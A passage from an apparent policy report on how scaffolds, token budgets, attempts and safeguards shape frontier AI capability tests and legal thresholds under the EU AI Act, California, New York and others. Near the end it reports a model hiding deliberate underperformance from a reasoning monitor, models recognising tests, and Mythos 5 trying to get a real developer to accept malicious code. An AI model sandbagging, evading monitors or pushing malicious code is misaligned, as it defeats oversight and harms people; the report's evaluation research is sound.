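| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Those a realistic attacker could use | No safety training that hides abilities; basic fine-tuning at least | An attacker's likely resources | Informal estimate of future gains | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements |
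| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No rule | No rule | Within a factor of 5 of human cost, for automated research only | No figure; strong argument recommended | Risk Report every three to six months; sooner if "significantly more capable" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Suitable scaffolds and other enhancements | No specific rule | No figure | Alert threshold before the critical level | Before first release, then after meaningful gains |
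| Microsoft (February 2025) | Whatever maximises performance | Fine-tuned for the capability | Scaled to attackers' resources | No figure | General screening first, then deeper tests |
| Meta (February 2025) | Those available to the attacker at the time | Prepared to match the threat scenario | May consider attackers' money and computing | No figure | During development and before release |
| xAI (August 2025) | Names benchmarks, not scaffolds | Safeguards on, for the limit on restricted queries | No figure | Fixed limits on behaviour | Before release |

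## What laws, codes and government guidance require

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Laws are harder to change, but most frontier AI laws use training compute to determine which models they cover and let developers choose the conditions of capability tests. The European Union goes furthest in regulating the tests. Its code of practice contains detailed rules on elicitation and two exemptions that depend on how one model compares with another.

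### The comparison in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Point 64 defines those capabilities by comparison, as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

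Neither point names a test condition. The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a new model has to match them in every respect or only in some. "Recorded" suggests that somebody has already made a measurement, and they must have used a particular scaffold. Claude Opus 5 solved at least as many of Li and colleagues' 63 command-line tasks as GPT-6 Astra in one scaffold, and half as many in another. No regulator would classify a model on 63 tasks, but a model closer to the edge of the frontier could match the leaders in one scaffold and fall well short in another.

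According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, a model qualifies for classification if appropriate technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

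For the second route, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. Most concern size and reach, such as the number of parameters and registered users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". This is the closest the Act comes to setting a test condition, though it doesn't require anyone to test the model with those tools. It still gives the Commission grounds to designate a model that seems ordinary when tested without tools but performs far better with a browser and a command line.

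### Compute as a substitute for testing

In practice, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A lower threshold of 10^23, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, helps to identify which models are general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

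According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the compute count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and stops at deployment. The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and says the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer after release.

A fixed threshold also becomes a poorer match for a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the EU's safety code say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 within a few years. They suggest remedies including a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, and thresholds that account for capabilities. Thresholds that account for capabilities would make test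 conditions matter again. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 after the *Digital Omnibus*, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026.

Test conditions already matter when a developer contests the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can argue at that point that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Benchmark scores well below the frontier would be natural evidence, so the developer has a reason not to look for a scaffold that raises them. The Commission must reject arguments that the developer has not sufficiently substantiated, which offers some protection. A sceptical official could reasonably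 demand results from several scaffolds, although the Act doesn't require them.

### A proposed benchmark test for the frontier

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the Commission's research service, sets out a detailed way to measure high-impact capabilities directly. It combines scores from several benchmarks into a single number, with weights set by principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its number reached that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Their worked example uses GPT-4o. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

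The study's case for robustness rests partly on evidence that models rank similarly across benchmarks. This is weak evidence of how rankings behave when the scaffold changes on the same benchmark. The worked example uses more than 30 models but only four benchmarks, all sets of questions or short programming problems, for which the scaffold matters least. The proposed full set adds SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and both need an agent scaffold. If all six benchmarks had equal weight, a 34-point gain from a better scaffold, like those seen on part of SWE-bench Verified, would move the combined score by almost 6 points.

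Hobbhahn and colleagues also want to save effort by ruling out models that do poorly on individual benchmarks. A model could then be ruled out because of an unsuitable scaffold before other tests could correct the error. They recommend a detailed standard procedure if developers are to assess themselves, with the benchmarks, reference model and procedure open to revision every six months. This would stop developers from choosing convenient settings, but it would not make the settings equally suitable for every model. The regulator would therefore do better to standardise a small set of different scaffolds and use each model's best result.

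### What the EU code requires of testers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the European Commission, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission how they comply by other means.

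The code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, a term it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Testers must minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deliberately underperforms. The code lists methods that include changing the scaffold, tools and test-time computing budget, fine-tuning the model and improving prompts.

At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. Their test setup must also match how people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. A skilled attacker and an ordinary customer may work very differently, so one setup will often not meet both requirements.

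Expected use includes uses the developer has not planned. If the developer knows that customers run similar models in a particular kind of system and cannot rule out the same use of its own model, it must also test its model in that kind of system. A company therefore could not test a coding model only in a bare command-line loop while customers were running comparable models in Claude Code or Codex. OpenAI's framework is similarly demanding in referring to the best available scaffolds, but it does not direct testers to look at how people use competing models.

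The code's elicitation rules do not specify a budget in people, time or money. Its security rules describe one class of attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If tokens cost €10 per million, €1 million would buy 100 billion of them, a thousand times the largest budget in the AI Security Institute's token study. An attacker would have other expenses and could not usefully spend everything on one task, but even a small part of that sum would exceed most test budgets.

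The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum evaluation period for most risks and methods. Teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and, as appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have engineers who can inspect the results for software bugs and refusals that lower scores. Such engineers would catch many of the failures in the scaffold experiments, such as GPT-OSS 20B's repeated calls to a tool that was missing in Codex.

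The code also requires scientific rigour. Its glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate it, such as repeating an evaluation under different conditions while varying individual parts of it, using large enough samples, and measuring statistical power. A developer that did all this could discover a rank reversal, or a score that depends heavily on one scaffold, before making its decision. But developers don't have to follow these examples and can try to demonstrate rigour in another way.

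### Reporting, margins and later changes

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities and how its scores compare across evaluation settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples may be enough to spot a recurring fault in the scaffold. The chance that at least one of the five shows the fault is 83% (1 − 0.7^5) if it affects 30% of runs, but only 23% if it affects 5%.

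Outsiders see much less, because publication is not always necessary and, where it is, a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards is enough. A competitor or independent researcher may therefore be unable to tell which scaffold produced a reassuring score.

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They choose its size but must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The risk levels must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. A developer could satisfy these rules with a margin of 5 points or 30 if it could justify the choice to the AI Office.

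The code's rules for what happens after release are stronger than those in most company frameworks. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Listed examples include access to more tools, an increase in the computing power available when the model runs, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. The improvement need not come from the developer. A result like that of Carlini's submission with Claude Code, which nearly solved CORE-Bench, could trigger an update if it came from a test of dangerous capabilities. The deadline is loose, however, because the developer need only finish the update within a reasonable time. It must also provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

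During development, signatories can use lighter tests that don't have to meet the elicitation standard. They use the results to help decide when to look more closely, which creates the same weakness as the automated screening at OpenAI and Microsoft. The consequences should be smaller in the EU, because a developer must complete the full assessment before release whatever the lighter tests show.

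### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A new model can get lighter treatment if it resembles an older one that the developer considers safe. Each risk is assessed separately, so a model might qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full assessment process with its risks found acceptable, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. There must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about how the model works. Developers are presumed to know enough about their own models, but this presumption covers another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company would therefore struggle to use a rival's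 closed model as its reference, which avoids comparisons between models that it can test with very different levels of access.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On all relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. Minor gains that do not materially increase the risk don't count.
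- Nothing else known about the new model, such as its design or safeguards, suggests a material increase in risk.

Meeting them removes four duties. The developer doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations before release, give independent researchers free access for testing afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. It can also skip the regular six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every identified risk. The developer must still assess the new model internally with state-of-the-art elicitation and send the AI Office a report that includes a justification for the exemption. An error in the comparison would therefore mostly remove the outside scrutiny that might have revealed it.

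Requiring a new model to score no higher than the reference on *all* the benchmarks makes it unlikely that a more capable model will pass by chance. Suppose the new model is truly 10 points better on each of five independent benchmarks with 50 tasks each. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the model has a 16% chance of scoring lower than the reference on a given benchmark, but only about a 0.01% chance of scoring lower on all five. However, with no tolerance for error, an honest developer whose model is exactly as capable as the reference would pass all five only about 3% of the time.

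Extra benchmarks protect much less against an unsuitable scaffold. If the scaffold holds the new model back on every benchmark, all its scores will be too low and it may easily qualify for the exemption. The benchmarks fall under the code's general rules on evaluation, so the elicitation standard should apply to them. But the exemption does not specify whether both models must run in the same scaffold, whether each should have its best one, or whether the developer can reuse the reference model's old score. An old score from a weak setup would usually make the new model look relatively stronger and so keep it from qualifying. The dangerous case is when a scaffold has been tuned for the reference model over years and the developer runs the new model in it without adapting the scaffold.

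The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. Under a strict reading, the new model should score clearly below the reference rather than tie with it, or the developer should show that any plausible lead is too small to matter. That would come close to the sounder rule described earlier, that the whole confidence interval must lie below a fixed limit. The rule would be much weaker if a developer read "negligible margin of error", in the same appendix, as permission to ignore any difference that isn't statistically significant.

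Exempt models probably cannot serve as references for later ones, which would stop developers from avoiding a fresh assessment through a long series of small increases. A reference model must have completed the full process. If it loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the model that relied on it. This wording implies that an exempt model has not completed the full process, but the code does not explicitly bar it from becoming a reference.

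### An exemption from security rules

A less prominent exemption could have more serious effects. Signatories must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

This exemption depends directly on rank but lacks the detail of the other. It doesn't specify benchmarks, a margin of error, or whether "inferior" means worse on average, worse at everything, or worse at whatever makes the model dangerous. Zarzycki's results for two small models show how eligibility could depend on the scaffold. Qwen3-Coder solved fewer software problems than Nemotron in one scaffold and more in another. Both models are open and far too weak to pose systemic risk, but if Qwen's developer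 had kept its weights secret, the first result would have supported an exemption and the second would have undermined it.

A mistake here would be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall stolen weights. The best protection in the text is a general instruction to interpret every rule in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that basis, the AI Office could reject a comparison that uses a single convenient scaffold, or one that relies on average scores when the closed model is better at hacking.

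### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, the Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other means, including source code.

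The power to evaluate matters most for test conditions, because the Office could run a model in a second scaffold instead of relying on the developer's scaffold. This takes skilled staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic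 about safety incidents.

The Commission has clarified who should be responsible for managing risk more than it has clarified how to run a test. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Commission's study of the code's eighth commitment, sets out how companies should divide oversight, management, monitoring and assurance. The commitment also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough computing resources. That could help a testing team that wants a larger token budget, but the commitment does not specify how large the budget should be.

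### California, New York and South Korea

Other laws also use compute to decide which developers they cover, usually with a threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further conditions | Main duties related to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Developer can contest the presumption | Evaluate with state-of-the-art protocols; report to the AI Office |
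| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Similar revenue threshold | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | The technology must also be advanced and its potential impact broad | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |

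California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its outcome, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

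None of these requirements specifies a scaffold, a token budget or a number of attempts. The developer chooses its thresholds and how to assess them, and must describe both. The description has some legal force, because California can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A promise to test with the best available scaffold could therefore become enforceable. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove such promises.

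SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The law leaves the criteria to the developer, who could count a major new tool as such a change or consider only changes to the weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. This would have covered test conditions without naming them, since anyone repeating a test needs to know the scaffold and settings. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of the original text with language modelled on California's law, which has no equivalent requirement. The amended act also leaves developers free to choose their test conditions.

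South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The government set the compute threshold for the Act's safety duties by decree, so it can revise the figure without a new law. To fall under those duties, a system must also meet other criteria, which require a judgement about how advanced the technology is. That judgement could involve comparing models, but the rules prescribe no benchmark for it.

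### Federal bills and official guidance

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill does not specify the test conditions, but would have the department choose them instead of the developer. One tester could then run every company's model under the same conditions, which is an advantage over self-assessment. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

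Government guidance deals with test settings much more directly than the laws do, but it is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out how to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute's researchers recommend comparing models over the same wide range of token budgets. Developers can decline this advice because the institute has no regulation to enforce, as the EU code's chairs pointed out in 2025.

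The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, treats the scaffold, tools and computing budget as part of a test's design. It advises evaluators to choose them to suit the test's purpose and to report them with the results. The guide from the International Network, whose members include Britain and the United States, similarly advises testers to record their settings.

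California's SB 53 could give such guidance some legal weight. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A company could still decide not to follow NIST's advice on reporting scaffolds and budgets. But if it committed in its framework to following that advice, it could breach the framework by publishing scores without those details.

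## Conditions used in actual threshold decisions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded for the first time that one of its models had reached a Critical threshold. Its Preparedness Framework lets testers choose the token budget and number of attempts. OpenAI's published account of the 2026 decision and outside evaluators' reports on other models show what testers chose and how fully they reported it.

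### OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. The post cites internal evaluations and expert assessments but gives no scores or test conditions. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it described the tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

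The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. Astra worked in the standard Codex scaffold at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access, debugging tools, the target's source code and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

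A 24-hour time limit could have changed this evidence. The testers would have recorded the operating system exploit but not the browser one, unless Astra had worked faster under a deadline. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and even two is a small number.

OpenAI does not report how many tokens Astra used, how many targets it attempted or how many runs failed. It also reports no run of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, so the gap between the two models' ratings could partly reflect the 64 subagents and the long working time. Other tests suggest that most of the gap comes from the models themselves. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking tasks, Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 or less, whether or not Astra also solved the task that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

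The security company Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so this result alone would not have shown that Astra met a definition that requires hardened targets. The lack of internet access may partly explain why Irregular saw no such attack, but the targets also differed, and the system card doesn't give Irregular's scaffold or token budget.

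Irregular's results might still have led to precautions, because OpenAI began strengthening its controls when it merely could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI estimates that one of those controls, monitoring, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

OpenAI gave less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw it recalled. On a private set of 20 more recent flaws, its highest success rate was 31.5%. The two scores are not directly comparable because ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines five attempts.

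### Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol

Later in September, OpenAI assessed two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity and biology. It relied partly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result of one comparison depends on the token budget.

ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Sol solved more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol when the two used similar numbers of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol's highest score, reached with many more tokens, was 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. That gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI reports no significance test for GPT-6 Sol's lead at similar token counts. The evidence for a rank reversal is therefore incomplete, but this is the closest case to one among the decisions examined here.

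OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol was not clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Safety Advisory Group judged that the new model was below the Critical level. A different token budget would probably not have changed that judgment, since GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on the private set of recent flaws, far less than Astra. The budget could have mattered under a rule like Anthropic's, which applies to models that are "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at equal token counts, but its maximum score was lower.

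OpenAI did not run its tests for Critical biological capability on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High level. In practice, this is a comparative trigger, and it relies on the assumption that a model that does worse on one set of tests will also do worse on the other. The High tests are about fixing problems with laboratory work, while the Critical tests involve predictions such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Astra is stronger overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did worse on one of the four Critical tests and about equally well on another. Skipping the tests was probably harmless, because Luna would have needed to beat every larger model by a clear margin to reach any of the Critical thresholds.

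### Claude Mythos Preview

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considers it too powerful for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the token budgets and numbers of attempts but does not name the scaffold.

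AISI ran its harder hacking challenges five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of runs at the expert level. The model had ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

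AISI sets no pass mark for these tests and does not link them to any of Anthropic's thresholds. It also does not describe Anthropic's own tests, so it is unclear from its account whether the company used different conditions.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The increase from three to six could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37). The evidence of improvement is stronger on a second simulated attack, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts and no model had completed before.

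AISI's test conditions differed from those Anthropic's customers get. In later tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI switched off some of the companies' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately provided internet access, according to Out-Law. One of the models, Mythos 5, tried to get a real software developer to accept malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI said its conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation.

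### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and let anyone download its weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time but less capable than the leading American models. The assessment did not trigger any obligation, but some rules depend on this kind of comparison. For example, the EU code has a security exemption for models that are inferior to an open one.

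CAISI used the ReAct scaffold for its agent tests, with a slightly modified version for ExploitBench. It allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million weighted tokens on the other two agent tests. Output tokens count in full, while input tokens get much less weight. CAISI does not state the number of attempts, but its standard errors are consistent with one attempt per task. For GLM-5.2's score of 39.3% on 285 hacking challenges, one attempt per task would give a standard error of √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 points, which matches the figure CAISI reports.

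| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

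CAISI used only one scaffold, so it could not test whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. It notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. Liu and Han found that changing the scaffold usually moved scores on that benchmark by less than 5 points. A different scaffold would therefore probably not erase GLM-5.2's 12-point deficit to Opus 4.8, but it is more likely to erase the 6-point deficit to GPT-5.5.

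Z.ai claims that GLM-5.2's coding ability lies between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark whose answers models are less likely to have seen in training. The two evaluations used different tasks as well as different scaffolds, so their disagreement does not show that the scaffold changed the order.

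The prompt could matter more than the scaffold for the mathematics results. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, but does not say whether it helped all the models equally. GLM-5.2 led Opus 4.8 by only 2 points on SMT 2025, so the prompt could have put GLM-5.2 ahead if it helped GLM-5.2 more.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Britain's AISI reached the same conclusion using 70 short tasks and five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a longer test. It trailed the leading models by about four months on the short tasks and seven on The Last Ones. AISI warned that it might have slightly underestimated open models because it had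 not tuned its tests for them.

The clearest example of a finding that depended on a test condition, in this case the number of attempts, involves another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and concludes that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. If the institutes had run only five of those attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the success. The average number of steps, which is less sensitive to a single lucky run, was 17 for Kimi K3, 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

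### Safeguards as a test condition

Safeguards can greatly lower a model's measured capability. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on writing exploits with its standard safeguards and with those of Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders more freedom. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks and Astra 2.4%. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90% and Astra 92%. The order changed, but the leads are small and OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so this does not establish a reversal. The choice of safeguards matters far more for a fixed threshold, since both models would score below a 50% threshold with standard safeguards and well above it under Daybreak Blue. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI published cyber benchmark results for it that were obtained under Daybreak Blue.

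CAISI turned off the American models' external safeguards for its capability tests but kept the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. In a separate test with the usual safeguards on, it counted how many messages each model completed before refusing or being blocked. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI did not report how many exploits the models completed in that test, so the results do not show which model would be most useful to an attacker who could not get around the safeguards.

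OpenAI's biology tests show that the way refusals are scored can move a model across a threshold. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, a score of 63.3%, which was below the 80% threshold. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also counted 16 refusals and partial answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out, as the research group SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, would give 86%.

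This choice probably did not affect Astra's High rating in biology. With it, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests instead of two, but OpenAI also gave High ratings to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which each exceeded the threshold on only two.

Reports in July 2026 described a similar effect on Claude Fable 5 after it returned to service with a new safety classifier. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, cites the news site Decrypt as reporting that the model's score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The classifier reportedly sent nine of the 12 tasks to another model, and the benchmark scored those as zero. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because nine zeros would limit the overall score to 25 if every task counted equally and had a maximum score of 100. The explanation is plausible, but this second-hand account is weaker evidence than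 OpenAI's own results.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests also assume that the model is trying. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. Evaluators raise reasoning effort to get a model's best performance, but doing so may also make the model more likely to recognise the test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned it was.

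OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide a deliberately poor performance. When Astra was told to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra held back only when instructed to, and OpenAI does not report that it did so on the threshold tests. Hidden underperformance would matter little for the Critical cybersecurity finding, since Astra had to produce working exploits. It would matter more for biology and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was below a threshold.

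### Gaps in reporting

The table shows what the evaluators reported about the main agent tests.

| Test | Scaffold | Budget per attempt | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra against a browser and an operating system | Codex, up to 64 subagents | Tokens not stated; up to 41 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Irregular, Astra on FrontierCyber | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
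| AISI, Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | Not stated | 100 million tokens | 10 | Not stated |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 and American models | ReAct | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | Not stated | External safeguards off for American models |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | Not stated | 100 million tokens | 10 | External safeguards off for American models |

None of these reports shows that a different reported condition would have changed a threshold decision. This is only weak evidence that the decisions were robust, because evaluators rarely published results for the same models and tasks under a second condition. OpenAI could have repeated the browser test with one agent instead of 64, or given GPT-5.6 Sol the same 41 hours as Astra. The second comparison would also have helped show whether the older model's High rating was too low.

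Missing details also make it hard to explain differences between published scores. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, but the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% without explaining the change. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a medical benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details secret. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had attacked and the details of its exploits because some systems might still be vulnerable. But publishing the number of tokens, attempts and failed runs would help attackers little, and would let outsiders judge how much the result depended on the test conditions.

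## Arguments over which condition should trigger obligations

OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and CAISI each chose their own test conditions and were not required to use the same ones. Researchers' proposals for deciding which condition should trigger obligations amount to six rules. A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these rules can differ.

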